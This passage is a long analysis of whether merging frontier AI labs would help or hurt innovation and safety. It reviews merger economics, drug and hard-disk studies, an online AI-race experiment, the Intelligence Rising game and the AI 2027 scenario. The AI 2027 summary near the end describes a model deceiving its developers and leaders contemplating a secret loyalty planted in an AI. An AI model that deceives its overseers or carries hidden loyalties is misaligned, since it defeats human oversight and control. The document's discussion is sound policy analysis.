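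*Mergers and Investments*, a survey by Lefouili and Madio (2025), explains why the two views are compatible. Firms have more reason to invent if they face competition beforehand, because they have little existing profit to lose, but less reason if they expect competition afterwards, because they will keep little of the gain. A merger of AI labs would weaken both kinds of competition, so it could either increase or reduce innovation overall.

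AI labs copy each other quickly. Korinek and Vipra found that OpenAI's GPT-4 had a clear lead in September 2023, but by November 2024, 16 labs had models that beat its original version. The labs still spent more than ever, although on Schumpeter's reasoning such quick copying should have discouraged expensive research. Korinek and Vipra compare them to the digital platforms of the early 2000s, which accepted years of losses because each hoped to dominate its market eventually. If the labs invest for the same reason, competition between them now depends partly on the hope of a future monopoly.

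Philippe Aghion and colleagues combined the two effects in a 2005 model in which innovation first rises with competition and then falls, forming an upside-down U. When competition is weak, more of it pushes evenly matched firms to innovate to get ahead, but when it is fierce, a firm that has fallen behind expects little profit from catching up.

Nobody knows which side of the inverted U's peak the AI labs are on. The leading models were nearly level in November 2024, when users preferred OpenAI's best model to Google's in about 55% of comparisons and to Anthropic's in about 58%. Competition this close should encourage innovation. Even if there are too many labs for the fastest progress, merging them all would end competition between them and leave fewer labs than the best number. The inverted U is also a poor guide to mergers. Lefouili and Madio point out that research on competition has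 mostly measured it by the number of firms or the similarity of their products, and neither measure captures what happens when former rivals start making decisions together.

### What the merged firm does with its labs

Federico, Langus and Valletti (2017), in *A Simple Model of Mergers and Innovation*, modelled those joint decisions. Several identical labs try to invent the same new product, and a lab that puts in more effort is more likely to succeed. A lab that succeeds alone earns 1. If exactly two rival labs succeed, each earns a smaller amount, δ. If three or more succeed, competition reduces their profits to zero.

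If two of the labs merge and one succeeds, a second success is worth nothing to their joint owner, which already has the product to sell. An independent lab would earn δ from that second success, at the first lab's expense. The merged firm therefore puts less effort into each lab. The labs outside the merger, which would include Chinese labs if the American ones merged, respond by trying harder. Total effort falls if the industry has few enough firms (fewer than 30 in one worked example). Consumers lose in all the cases that Federico and colleagues worked out, mainly because the merged firm's two labs no longer compete on price.

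*Duplicative research, mergers and innovation* (Denicolò and Polo, 2018) points out that this result depends on the merged firm dividing its effort evenly between its labs. When rival firms race for the same patent, some of their spending is wasted, because a second lab that makes the same discovery adds nothing new. A merged firm can avoid this waste, so it might do better to close one lab and put all its effort into the other.

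In one of their examples, only two firms are in the race, and a lab's chance of success is the square root of what it spends, so a lab that spends 1 is certain to succeed. Their formulas give these results for a minor and a major invention:

| Value of the invention | Total spending, two rivals | Total spending, merged firm | Chance of success, two rivals | Chance of success, merged firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
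| 1 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 64% | 56% |
| 2.5 | 1.18 | 1 | 95% | 100% |

The merger makes the minor invention less likely. It makes the major one certain, and for less money.

Advanced AI looks more like the major invention. Denicolò and Polo also found that mergers are more likely to help when rivals' projects tend to succeed or fail together. This is probably true of the frontier labs' projects, since they train similar kinds of models on similar data. But no lab can guarantee success in AI research by spending enough, least of all in alignment, so closing a lab saves money but creates a real chance of missing the discovery.

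In both of the 2017–18 models, a firm earns nothing unless it innovates, which leaves out the replacement effect. In *Mergers and R&D Investment* (Moraga-González and Motchenkova, 2026), firms that fail to innovate can go on selling their existing products. A merger can then raise or lower research spending, depending on the type of market, how costly research is and how likely it is to succeed. The merger is more likely to increase research if the merged firm's divisions share knowledge while they do their research. If they share only finished inventions, each may wait for the other to invent something, which could plausibly happen with former OpenAI and Google teams in one project.

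Economic theory alone can't establish whether less competition would increase or reduce innovation in AI, because textbooks contain good reasons to expect either. In *The National Security Case for Public AI*, Ganesh Sitaraman and Alex Pascal, who favour a large public role in AI, call it textbook economics that unregulated firms with little competition fail to innovate. That claim is too strong.

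### Pooled compute and parallel approaches

A merger of AI labs would also pool their chips. If three labs have equal compute and a lab's research speed rises with the square root of its compute, the merged lab would work √3, or about 1.7, times as fast as each original lab. It would finish a 12-month project in about seven months, compared with four if speed rose in proportion to compute.

The square root is an assumption. Denicolò and Polo cite estimates that inventions rise with research spending raised to a power between a half and two thirds. With a power of two thirds, the merged lab would be 2.1 times as fast. Those estimates are for research spending in general, and AI compute may behave differently. Gan's equations for an AI takeoff imply a speed-up of only about 1.4 times.

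Whether 1.7 is an improvement for the industry depends on how much the three labs were repeating each other's work. If they all did the same research, together they discovered no more than one lab would, and the merger raises the pace from 1 to 1.7. If their work never overlapped, they produced three labs' worth of findings, and a merged lab that follows a single research plan lowers the total from 3 to 1.7. The merger leaves the total unchanged when about 63% of each lab's work duplicates what both of the others are doing. Secrecy makes the overlap hard to measure and prevents separate labs from using all of each other's findings.

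Working faster doesn't help much if the lab has picked the wrong approach. Suppose that a problem has three possible solutions, each with an independent 40% chance of working, and that one of the old labs needs 12 months to test one. If the three labs try different approaches, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.6³, or 78%. A merged lab that tests them one at a time, 1.7 times as fast, is ahead at first and then falls behind:

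| Months from the start | Three labs, one approach each | Merged lab, one approach at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0% | 40% |
| 12 | 78% | 40% |
| 14 | 78% | 64% |
| 21 | 78% | 78% |

Trying different approaches helps less if they share a weakness. Suppose three approaches all rest on one assumption that has a 50% chance of being true, and each independently works 80% of the time if it is. Each approach has a 40% chance of working, but the chance that at least one works is about 50%, compared with 78% if the approaches were fully independent.

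The economist Richard Nelson argued in 1961 that a sponsor should pay for several designs at first and drop the weaker ones as results come in, because early guesses about which design will work best are unreliable and early work is cheap compared with full development. Arrow made much the same argument a year later and added that each decision to continue or stop should draw on everything learned from all the projects, which firms can't do if they keep secrets from each other.

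Arrow's condition favours a merger. A single project could run three teams on three approaches, each with a third of the chips, match the 78%, and let the teams learn from each other. But its managers would have to keep paying for approaches they don't believe in, and the history of language models gives some reason to doubt that they would. Researchers at Google Brain invented the transformer, the design behind these models, and DeepMind led much of the rest of the field. Yet according to Korinek and Vipra, the rapid rise of language models took both by surprise, while OpenAI had bet on them first. A single project run by the most admired researchers of 2018 might well have put its compute into other approaches.

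### Training costs, prices and access

Training a frontier model costs a great deal before the model earns anything, but serving each additional customer costs little. Korinek and Vipra cite estimates that the compute used to train Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023 cost $130 million, and that spending on compute for frontier systems had roughly tripled every year. If a training run costs $1 billion and five labs train similar models, they spend $5 billion on what one lab could have provided for $1 billion. An industry is a natural monopoly if one firm can supply the whole market more cheaply than several can.

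Rising training costs favor having fewer AI labs, but the market is also growing, and Korinek and Vipra could not tell whether costs or the market would grow faster. They also note that the lab with the best model can use it to build the next one sooner, which could leave a single winner even without a merger. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) argues that large fixed costs point to fewer projects but not necessarily to one. If the revenue from AGI is more than twice the cost of training it, a second project can enter, take half the revenue and still cover its costs. Investors would then fund two projects even though one would cost less.

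The saving on training would probably not lower prices for customers. Firms that sell near-identical products undercut each other until the price is close to the running cost. Economists call this Bertrand competition, and Korinek and Vipra thought the AI market of 2024 came close to it. A monopolist sets its price by what customers will pay and what it costs to serve one more of them, so in the example of the $60 service, it charges $80 whether training cost $1 billion or $5 billion. Half of the customers leave, and customers as a group are worse off by $600,000 a month, of which the monopolist gains only $400,000.

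The firmest prediction in this body of theory is that a profit-seeking merged lab would charge more. Moraga-González and Motchenkova found that consumers always lose when a merger reduces research. Even when a merger increases research, the higher prices usually outweigh the better products, unless the merging firms can share their research or sell mostly different things. AI labs could share a lot of research, so customers might gain from a merger if it led to much better models. Prices would rise less if capable open models remained available, because anyone can download and run those, so the merged lab could charge extra only for what its own model did better.

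Access also depends on when a lab releases its models. Between March 2023 and November 2024, OpenAI released seven updates to GPT-4 and cut the cost of a given amount of output by 92%. Several updates came shortly after a rival took first place in a public ranking. The timing suggests that competition brought some releases forward, though better technology would have lowered costs even without rivals. Forethought expects a single project to sell less advanced models to fewer people, because it would lose nothing to competitors by keeping its best models to itself.

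Regulators have ways to limit this. Sitaraman and Pascal want AI labs to follow the rules that American law has long applied to utilities. A non-discrimination rule would make a lab serve all customers on equal terms. A separation rule would stop the lab from competing with businesses that depend on its models, as earlier laws stopped railways from owning the coal companies whose coal they carried. Sitaraman and Pascal also warn that a government with only one supplier can't go elsewhere if that supplier raises its price or refuses to sell.

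Forethought suggests limiting a single project to basic training and safety testing, and letting many companies adapt its models and sell access to them. Competition would keep the resellers' margins low, but the project could still charge all of them a monopoly price, so the scheme would also need a rule on the project's prices. Forethought concedes that such safeguards would be matters of policy, and a government can reverse a policy more easily than a firm can ignore its competitors.

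A publicly funded project could in principle offer better access than competing firms do. If taxpayers paid for the training, the project could sell its models at the running cost, $60 in the example, or publish the weights for anyone to use. Korinek and Vipra say a trained model would ideally be distributed for free, because one person's use of it takes nothing from anyone else. They add that free distribution would stop being feasible once a model was dangerous enough. But a government might merge the labs because it thought that point was near.

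### When slower innovation is the aim

If a merged lab innovated more slowly, Thierer would count that against the merger, while people who want more time for safety would see it as a benefit. Better models of innovation won't settle this disagreement, because the two sides can agree on how much a merger slows innovation and still disagree about whether that is good. Korinek and Vipra worry a good deal about concentration, but they accept that governments may have to give up some of the benefits of competition for safety if AI becomes dangerous enough.

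The disagreement narrows a little if we separate capability research from safety research. The replacement effect weakens the motive for inventions that bring in customers, but much safety research brings in few. Arrow explained why firms neglect such work. Basic research is useful mainly as an input to other research, and a firm can rarely charge for it. The firm profits only by keeping the results from others, which makes everyone's research less efficient. A merged lab would keep more of the benefit of its own safety research because fewer outsiders could use it for free. It might therefore do less capability research and more safety research.

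That is about the best outcome economic theory allows for a merger, and it is still a conjecture. The merger models don't distinguish research that makes a product more powerful from research that makes it safer. Customers also pay for some kinds of safety, such as reliability, so a lab with rivals has a commercial reason to provide them.

The merged lab could use a third of the pooled compute to match the pace of one of the old labs and give the rest to safety research, or use all of it to go 1.7 times as fast. A private monopolist has some reason to hold back because its new products would replace its own existing ones (the replacement effect), but this gives it no reason to spend the spare compute on safety.

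## Statistical studies of mergers and innovation

Economic theory doesn't settle whether merging the labs would speed up research or slow it down. Economists have also measured what happened after past mergers. Most studies of mergers between direct competitors find that innovation fell afterwards, sometimes steeply. But much of this evidence comes from drug companies, and hardly any comes from mergers that left one firm in control of an industry.

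### Separating cause from effect

The effect of a merger is hard to isolate because companies choose when to merge and with whom. A drug company may buy a rival because its own research is going badly, in which case its patenting might have fallen even without the deal. Comparing its patenting before and after the merger could therefore overstate how much of the decline the merger caused.

Economists usually estimate a merger's effect by comparing merged firms with similar firms that stayed independent. Suppose two firms filed 100 patents a year between them before they merged and 60 afterwards, while a similar pair that never merged went from 100 to 90. The merged pair's total fell by 40, but it would probably have fallen by 10 anyway, so economists attribute the other 30 to the merger. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that both pairs would have followed parallel trends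 without the merger. To make that assumption more plausible, researchers match each merging firm with independent firms that looked just as likely to merge. They can't match on information missing from the data, such as an executive's private knowledge that a promising drug is about to fail.

*Bridging Quasi-Experimental and Structural Approaches for Robust Evaluation of US Airline Mergers* (2025) describes another reason trends can diverge. If the merging firms already competed less fiercely than the others, the two groups may react differently to the same change in costs.

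When there are too few mergers to compare, economists can build a model of the industry, set its costs so that the simulated firms behave as the real ones did, and simulate what would have happened under a different merger policy. They can use the model to study mergers that never took place, but the results are only as reliable as the modeller's understanding of what drives the firms.

### Drug companies

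*How mergers affect innovation* (Haucap, Rasch and Stiebale, 2019) uses matching to study mergers between drug companies in Europe. It identifies the competitors in each affected market from the European Commission's merger reports, so it can track rivals as well as the merged firms. According to *Non-price Effects of Mergers and Acquisitions* (Haucap and Stiebale, 2023), a review for the Commission, patenting fell within four years by more than 40% at the merged firms and by 25% at their rivals. The decline came mainly from technologies in which both merging firms had held patents. Frontier AI labs overlap in most of what they do, so on this evidence they would be bad candidates for a merger.

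The fall at the rivals is surprising, because in the model by Federico and colleagues, firms outside a merger put more effort into research. In a model by Haucap and colleagues, rivals also cut back if research costs enough relative to its returns. Another explanation is that some of these markets may have been running out of good ideas, which would have reduced patenting at every firm in them and perhaps prompted the mergers too. Matching might not control for that. Patents are also an imperfect measure of invention, since firms file some of them only to block competitors, and a merged firm has one fewer competitor to block. But research spending also fell, so the decline was probably not limited to patent filings.

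Haucap and Stiebale's review covers several other studies. Ornaghi, who also studied drug mergers, found that patenting fell by more than 25% and research spending by about 6%. Szücs studied mergers between competitors that the European Commission had scrutinised, and found that the acquired firms cut research spending by 7 to 10% a year. Morzenti's study came closer to an experiment because it used a rule change in 2000, when the United States raised the size at which firms must notify the authorities of a merger, exempting hundreds of smaller deals. The exempted mergers led to 30% less patenting.

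Other studies found that mergers increased innovation. Bena and Li reported this across a broad set of industries, as did Entezarkheir and Moshiri for American manufacturers between 1980 and 2003. But Entezarkheir and Moshiri couldn't separate mergers of competitors from mergers of firms in different businesses, which didn't compete to begin with. Haucap and Stiebale concluded that mergers between competitors reduce innovation on average, particularly in concentrated industries that do a lot of research.

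*Killer Acquisitions* (Cunningham, Ederer and Ma, 2021) followed more than 16,000 drug projects at over 4,000 companies to see which ones survived when companies merged. It counted a purchase as overlapping if the buyer already had a drug for the same kind of disease that worked in the same way. Projects bought by an overlapping company were 23.4% less likely to stay in development than projects bought by other drug companies, though the two groups had developed similarly before the purchase. In one case, Questcor, which had a monopoly on a drug for infantile spasms, bought the American rights to a synthetic competitor in 2013 and did not develop it.

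Cunningham and colleagues tested several innocent explanations for the buyers' behavior. If buyers were just picking the best of several projects, the effect should disappear for companies with only one drug, but it didn't. If they wanted the scientists, they should have kept more of them, but only 22% of the inventors went to work for the buyer, and those who did became no more productive. Overlapping purchases also clustered just below the price at which the buyer would have had to notify the authorities, which suggests that some buyers were deliberately avoiding scrutiny. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that 5.3 to 7.4% of the acquisitions in their data were made to kill a competing product.

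Economists Incorporated's *“Killer Acquisitions” in the Pharmaceutical Industry* objects that the study tracks development activity, not whether drugs reach the market. A company that already sells a similar drug may just recognise a failure sooner. Cunningham and colleagues themselves call the overall effect on welfare ambiguous, because the chance of being bought encourages people to start new drug projects.

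Buyers shut down acquired drug projects mainly in markets with few competing drugs and where the buyer's own patent had years to run. An AI lab today has many competitors and keeps a lead for months at most, so it has little to gain from shelving a rival's model. A lab that had merged with all its American rivals would have more to protect. It would also close overlapping projects as a matter of policy, since avoiding duplicated work is one of the reasons for merging.

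### Hard disks

Hard disk drive makers are a closer match for AI labs because they are a few global firms selling a fast-improving and nearly interchangeable product. Igami and Uetake (2020), in *Mergers, Innovation, and Entry-Exit Dynamics*, studied how a dozen of them became three between 1996 and 2016. In their model, at most one firm at a time gets a turn, and it can leave the industry, invest in innovation, offer to buy a rival or do nothing. They inferred production costs from market shares, then found the costs of innovating and merging that best explained what the firms did.

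Igami and Uetake write on an LSE blog that a firm's incentive to innovate rises steeply as the number of firms goes from one to three, then levels off beyond four or five. They call this a plateau, in contrast to the inverted U of Aghion and colleagues. The replacement effect holds a monopolist back, while two or three firms have to get ahead of each other. In a crowded industry, weak firms stop investing because they expect to leave soon.

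They then reran the industry's history under different merger rules. Igami and Uetake (2019) give these averages in a set of slides:

| Rule | Mergers | Innovations | Average number of firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mergers allowed down to one firm | 6.1 | 45.5 | 5.8 |
| Down to two | 4.9 | 47.8 | 6.1 |
| Down to three (roughly US practice) | 4.2 | 48.8 | 6.2 |
| Down to four | 3.6 | 49.4 | 6.3 |
| Down to six | 2.7 | 50.5 | 6.5 |

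In the simulation, allowing mergers all the way to monopoly produces about 7% fewer innovations than allowing them only until three firms remain. The loss is limited partly because monopoly arrives late, if at all, so the industry still has almost six firms on average. The permissive rule also attracts early investment from firms hoping to become the monopolist or be bought by it. Neither effect would reduce the loss if a government merged the AI labs all at once.

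In a working paper, Igami and Uetake (2016) concluded that mergers should be blocked once five firms were left, but in the published version they found that a threshold of three was about right. The difference matters little, since in 2016 they estimated that the stricter rule would raise total welfare by only 0.3%. Letting firms merge into a monopoly lowered welfare by 15%. Consumers lost 24%, while the firms' profits more than doubled.

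But the industry never had only one or two firms, so the steep part of the curve is an extrapolation. Such cases would have been hard to find elsewhere in high technology, because between 1996 and 2011 the American authorities blocked every high-tech merger they reviewed that would have left one or two significant competitors. The 2016 version also treats the steady growth in disk capacity as independent of what firms do, and innovation in the model means retooling factories to keep up. The main question for AI is whether a merger would slow the underlying technology, which the 2016 model rules out by assumption.

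*Mergers and Innovation* (Bennato, Davies and colleagues, 2019) compared innovation before and after the last round of disk mergers, the deals of 2011 and 2012 that took the industry from five firms to three. At Seagate, research spending, patents and new products all increased, and the cost of storage to users fell. At Western Digital, the results were mixed. The study covers only one industry and three deals made at nearly the same time, and it is hard to find an unaffected firm for comparison when the whole industry is merging. Still, it is evidence that consolidation to three firms need not hurt innovation.

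### Bell's patents

The US government accused the Bell System, the American telephone monopoly, of shutting other companies out of the market for telephone equipment. Under a 1956 antitrust settlement, Bell had to license all its existing patents free of charge. In *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017) compared later inventions that built on Bell's patents with those that built on closely matched patents from other owners. The settlement increased follow-on innovation by 17%, mostly by young and small companies.

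The published version, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020), adds that the increase lasted but occurred only outside telecommunications. Another version, by Schnitzer, Watzinger and colleagues, notes that the decree had left Bell as both the telephone company and its own equipment maker. A newcomer could use Bell's inventions for free, but in telecommunications it still faced the same monopolist. The estimate rests on a single event, and it would be too high if, even without the decree, interest in Bell's technologies had been going to grow faster than interest in the matched patents.

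The decree gave outsiders access to a monopolist's knowledge while leaving its laboratory intact. A government could similarly require a merged AI project to license its methods to outsiders, and the Bell result suggests that small firms in other fields would make good use of them. It could also require separate labs to license their safety techniques to one another, which would provide some of the benefit of pooling without a merger.

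### Recent studies of technology companies

Ederer, Seibel and Simcoe (2025), in *Digital (Killer?) Acquisitions*, studied about 1,200 purchases by eight technology companies, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Facebook. After a purchase, other inventors cited the start-up's patents more often than comparable patents, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that big technology companies mostly buy start-ups to suppress their technology. However, Berger, Calligaris and colleagues (2025), in *Acquisitions and their effect on start-up innovation*, used data from 60 countries between 2001 and 2021 and found that start-ups patent less after being acquired and that the buyer's own patenting doesn't rise to compensate. Both findings could be true if existing inventions become more widely known while the team that made them produces fewer new ones. *Slack Acquisitions*, on the CLS Blue Sky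 Blog, describes how this can happen even when the buyer doesn't intend to suppress the technology, because the buyer absorbs it but never realises its full potential.

Ederer and colleagues also found that three years after a purchase, only 45% of the start-up's employees still worked for the buyer. The citations rose most where fewer employees stayed, which suggests that people took what they knew to their next jobs. A merged AI project that lost more than half of its researchers would fail at much of its purpose, though researchers would have fewer places to go if every leading American lab had joined.

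Neither study is about mergers of equals, and Ederer and colleagues deliberately left out large deals between established competitors. ITIF's *Private Target M&As Heightened Expected Innovation Outcomes Versus Public Targets* (2026) summarises a closer comparison by Farida and colleagues (2026). They found better innovation outcomes when a listed company buys a private one than when two listed companies merge, and suggest that private firms tend to contribute inventions while listed ones are better at selling them. Frontier labs already do both, so they have less of this benefit to gain from merging.

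Recent work on AI companies contains more argument than measurement. In the legal analysis *Mergers & Cooptive Acquisitions*, Kazimirov (2025) argues that large technology companies have protected themselves by partnering with the developers of leading models and absorbing smaller start-ups. The Federation of American Scientists worries that "reverse acquihires", in which a large company takes a start-up's people without buying the start-up, will leave new AI firms short of capital by depriving investors of their payoff. Ordinary acquisitions seem to encourage investment. Jin, Leccese and Wagman (2025) found that venture investment rose in the business areas of American start-ups acquired between 2014 and 2016, including those bought by the big platforms.

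### From past mergers to a single AI project

These studies are decent evidence that a merger between two profit-seeking labs would reduce their research, but weak evidence of how much. Antitrust authorities block the mergers they consider most harmful, so those mergers never enter the data. The estimates would therefore understate how much research would be lost by merging all the leading labs.

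Other differences suggest that a merger would slow AI research less than it slows drug research. A drug company that merges can cut its research budget and pass the savings to shareholders. A merged AI lab would inherit a large stock of chips that earn nothing if they sit idle, so it might keep up its research until it needed to order more. The drug companies' decline was also measured over four years, whereas Gan's three racing labs finish their takeoff in 18 months. A slowdown that took four years to develop could come too late to do either good or harm.

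Supporters of a merger can also argue that drug companies are the wrong comparison because progress in frontier AI depends on the largest training run anyone can afford. Some evidence supports this. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) notes that Intel dominated microprocessors for almost 50 years while their price fell dramatically. Genakos, Valletti and Verboven, in a study of mobile phone operators cited by Bennato and colleagues, found that investment per operator was higher in concentrated markets, though total investment was not. If the biggest single project matters most, investment per firm is the better measure. Currie Munce, a disk-drive veteran, told Igami and Uetake that the industry "has to pool people & talents" to make further breakthroughs, but another veteran, Reggie Murray, told them that most mergers were meant to kill competitors.

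*The Effect of Mergers on Innovation* (Das, Mayskaya and Nikandrova, 2026) provides the best theoretical support for this view. In its model, nobody knows at first whether an innovation is feasible. A merger can make the first breakthrough more likely and earlier, but with fewer follow-up inventions. Merging is more attractive when research outcomes are highly uncertain than when the path is clear. This arguably favours pooling alignment research, where nobody knows what will work, more than pooling the work of making models larger.

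Scale is a good argument for having three strong labs instead of six weak ones, and the disk-drive evidence is compatible with that. It is a weaker argument for merging them all into one. In Igami and Uetake's model, innovation drops off below three firms because nobody is left to overtake the leader. Having more chips doesn't restore that pressure, though competition from Chinese labs might. A government project could also be driven by something other than profit, in which case studies of companies are a poor guide to its pace.

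These studies measure patents, products, research spending and prices, not catastrophic risk, and like the merger models they don't separate safety research from capability research. A study of the Covid-19 pandemic by Bryan and colleagues, which Haucap and Stiebale describe, comes closest to measuring how racing affects the kind of research firms choose. When more firms competed to develop drugs, they shifted towards projects that were quicker to finish and less promising. If AI labs behave the same way, competition could be crowding out slow work on alignment even while it increases total research.

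## Experiments, exercises and written scenarios

Nobody can rerun the Covid pandemic with fewer drug companies, but researchers studying AI have put people into an artificial race and watched what they chose, asked them to play governments and labs, and written out a possible future month by month. The experiment contains the most real behaviour. In a written scenario, the writers decide everything, including whether a merger works.

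### An online race between two companies

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. After dropouts, timeouts and failed comprehension tests, the main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs. Each person played a company racing one other company to develop a technology.

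In every round, both players chose between safe development, which moved their company forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps. If both chose safe development, each earned 1 token, worth 2p. If both chose unsafe development, each earned 2 tokens. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 tokens and the safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each round, for an average of nine rounds. The player whose company had moved further won 100 tokens, and if they tied, each won 50.

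A winner who had made unsafe choices could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race, but losers faced no such risk. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen the unsafe option, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

These rules give the following expected earnings per player in a nine-round race, in tokens:

| | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
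|---|---|---|---|
| Both always safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both always unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| One unsafe choice, against a rival who is always safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Share of unsafe choices that participants made | 64% | 56% | 56% |

A player can beat a rival who always chooses safe by choosing unsafe just once, which carries little risk even when the maximum risk is 90%. If both players keep choosing unsafe at the higher risk levels, they ruin themselves. Someone who controlled both companies would choose safe when the maximum risk is 60% or 90%, but would choose unsafe nearly every time when it is 10%. Fudenberg and Koh's results imply that a merged firm would behave in much the same way when the danger is low.

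Overall, participants chose the unsafe option about 58% of the time. Fernández Domingos and Han predicted in advance that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that people's appetite for risk would affect how often they chose the unsafe option. The data supported neither prediction. The 10% group, which they added later, was somewhat more reckless than the others.

The rival's last move mattered more. In the main analysis, the odds of an unsafe choice were about twice as high if the rival had just chosen unsafe as if the rival had just chosen safe, which suggests that players copied both safe and unsafe play. But this result came from looking through the data afterwards. The regression that Fernández Domingos and Han had planned beforehand allows each pair its own general level of unsafe play. In that regression, the effect of the rival's move after a player's own safe move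 is less than half as large and narrowly misses statistical significance, so part of the apparent copying may just be that some pairs were more reckless than others.

The evidence for the finding in the paper's title is weaker still. When both players had just chosen safe, a player who was behind was more likely to switch to unsafe than one who was ahead. This difference was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis, and only just (p = 0.048). After a player's own unsafe choice, the estimate is reversed, and players who were ahead were more likely to choose unsafe again. The experiment is only slight evidence that falling behind makes people reckless, though the idea is plausible.

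The experiment offers little direct evidence about the number of labs, because every participant had exactly one rival. Nobody played alone or against more than one rival, so the results can't show how much of the unsafe play the rival caused or whether more rivals would make it worse. The stakes were also small, with a first prize worth £2. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas the catastrophe in most race models hurts everyone. Participants were also individuals spending 20 minutes on a website, with no board, safety team or regulator to influence their choices.

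If the copying is real, it suggests why the number of labs might matter. A player with one rival can answer restraint with restraint, but a player with four rivals who responds to one's carelessness also punishes the three who behaved well, so a single reckless lab could make the rest careless too. That would favour two labs over five, but it wouldn't show that one is better than two. The players also saw each other's choices after every round, which real labs don't. Fernández Domingos and Han recommend transparency, monitoring and credible commitments, all of which are possible with separate labs. Running the same game with one, two, three and five companies would be cheap, and we would learn more about mergers from it than from this version.

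### Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game in which teams play the American and Chinese governments and large technology companies, all trying to develop extremely powerful AI. By the time *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019) described a looser version of the game, its designers had held 30 sessions of it. In the later version, each team chooses up to two policy actions a turn and divides up its research effort, secretly if it chooses. A facilitator then decides what happens, often with dice. The basic game has only two company teams, so at most two American labs could merge.

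*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. It relies mostly on the memories of three facilitators, who also helped design the game. They filled in a form after 17 of the games and wrote client reports after about a quarter. Each listed what he remembered, and a colleague who had not run any games helped them sort the lists into themes.

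They give no count of mergers or nationalisations, but recall that governments often tried to nationalise companies or form partnerships with them towards the end of a game. Direct competition between the US and China, which often required such a nationalisation or partnership, occurred in "a large minority of games". Complete nationalisation was rarer on the American side than on the Chinese side. The US government often formed a public-private partnership instead, supplying military protection while the companies kept the final decision on deployment. Players very rarely invoked the Defense Production Act. Some of these partnerships would not count as mergers, since the government can protect two labs without putting them under one management.

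Gruetzemacher and colleagues judge that nationalisation solved the coordination problem best and gave players the greatest chance of winning, especially when they combined it with an international agreement. This evidence for a single project comes from only a small number of games, and secret cheating could still wreck the agreement.

The rules also favour consolidation. Several teams often reach the most advanced AI on the last turn, and each then rolls separately to see whether its system is safe. If any roll fails, the story ends badly. Suppose each roll has a 70% chance of success. Three separate labs would all succeed 34% of the time, while one equally careful merged lab would succeed 70% of the time. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether a single failure of real AI would ruin everything, so a game with that rule built in can't settle the matter.

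Other rules make an American takeover harder. Facilitators required the US government to pass an extra check before nationalising a company, to represent opposition in Congress or a court challenge, and they did not all resolve such attempts in the same way. Full nationalisation is therefore rare in America partly because the game assumes it is difficult. The rules also account for some of the trouble caused by elections, which take place every four years of game time and are decided partly by dice. The facilitators found that a change from a Democratic to a Republican president usually disrupted trust and existing agreements. If the players' idea of a new president is realistic, a government project would be more exposed to this disruption than a private lab.

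The players' choices are better evidence than the outcomes. In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy the most advanced AI the option of waiting. No team in any of the 43 games delayed because of imminent safety concerns. These players had heard of the risks. At least 39 games included some players with expert knowledge of AI, and five took place at effective altruism conferences, where concern about AI is common. Some players did agree to pause earlier in the game, and this often helped.

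Nationalising a company didn't lead any team to hold back at the last moment. This counts against the expectation that a merged lab would wait once it was free from rivals. However, a team that had merged with its domestic competitors usually still had a foreign one, and players may have rushed because the game was about to end and they wanted to see what happened.

### *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project has written two long scenarios that treat the trailing labs in opposite ways. The first, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), drew on about 25 tabletop exercises. It tells a single story with two endings, so it can't show how often the players in those exercises merged the labs.

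In the story, a fictional company called OpenBrain leads its American rivals by three to nine months. China consolidates first, gradually gathering its best researchers around a company called DeepCent. In August 2027 the White House draws up a contingency plan to take the trailing American companies' data centres under the Defense Production Act and give them to OpenBrain. In the ending where OpenBrain slows down, the White House carries out a gentler version of this plan. That November, the president negotiates with the trailing companies, whose leaders accept soft nationalisation in return for concessions, including a place in the project. He then uses the Act to shut down the AGI projects of the top five of them and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute rises from 20% to 50%, against about 10% for China.

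Humans keep control in this ending, but the most important safety decisions come before the merger. In October, a committee of company leaders and officials votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, finds that its best model has been deceiving it, shuts the model down and builds a weaker one whose reasoning people can read. The old model sped up AI research 70-fold and the new one only 20-fold, so OpenBrain loses its lead over DeepCent. The government merges the labs to win that lead back. The American rivals are hardly a source of danger in the scenario, and in July they even lobby for regulation to slow OpenBrain down.

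The merger in *AI 2027* gives OpenBrain enough chips to follow the cautious approach it has already chosen and still stay ahead of China. By February 2028, OpenBrain is in front again. This is a coherent argument for pooling compute, but it differs from the argument that domestic rivals make each other reckless.

In the scenario, the merger also creates a new danger. Some of the project's leaders fantasise about taking over the world, perhaps by giving the AI a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve them. They hold back because some have scruples, some fear that their allies or the AIs would betray them, and the readable model makes a secret loyalty harder to hide. The committee then requires its full membership to approve changes to the AI's instructions and lets all members see the logs of everyone's conversations with it. The committee now has five to ten technology executives,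 some from the former rivals, and five to ten officials, including the president. In effect, the labs continue to check each other within the project. Whether they would do so in reality depends on how the executives and officials would behave, which the scenario stipulates.

Kokotajlo and colleagues say the slowdown ending is not a recommendation. They first wrote the racing ending, which they found most plausible, and then looked for the most likely way for humans to stay in control from the same starting point. The slowdown ending is no evidence that merging works, because they chose its good outcome in advance.

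### *AI 2040: Plan A*

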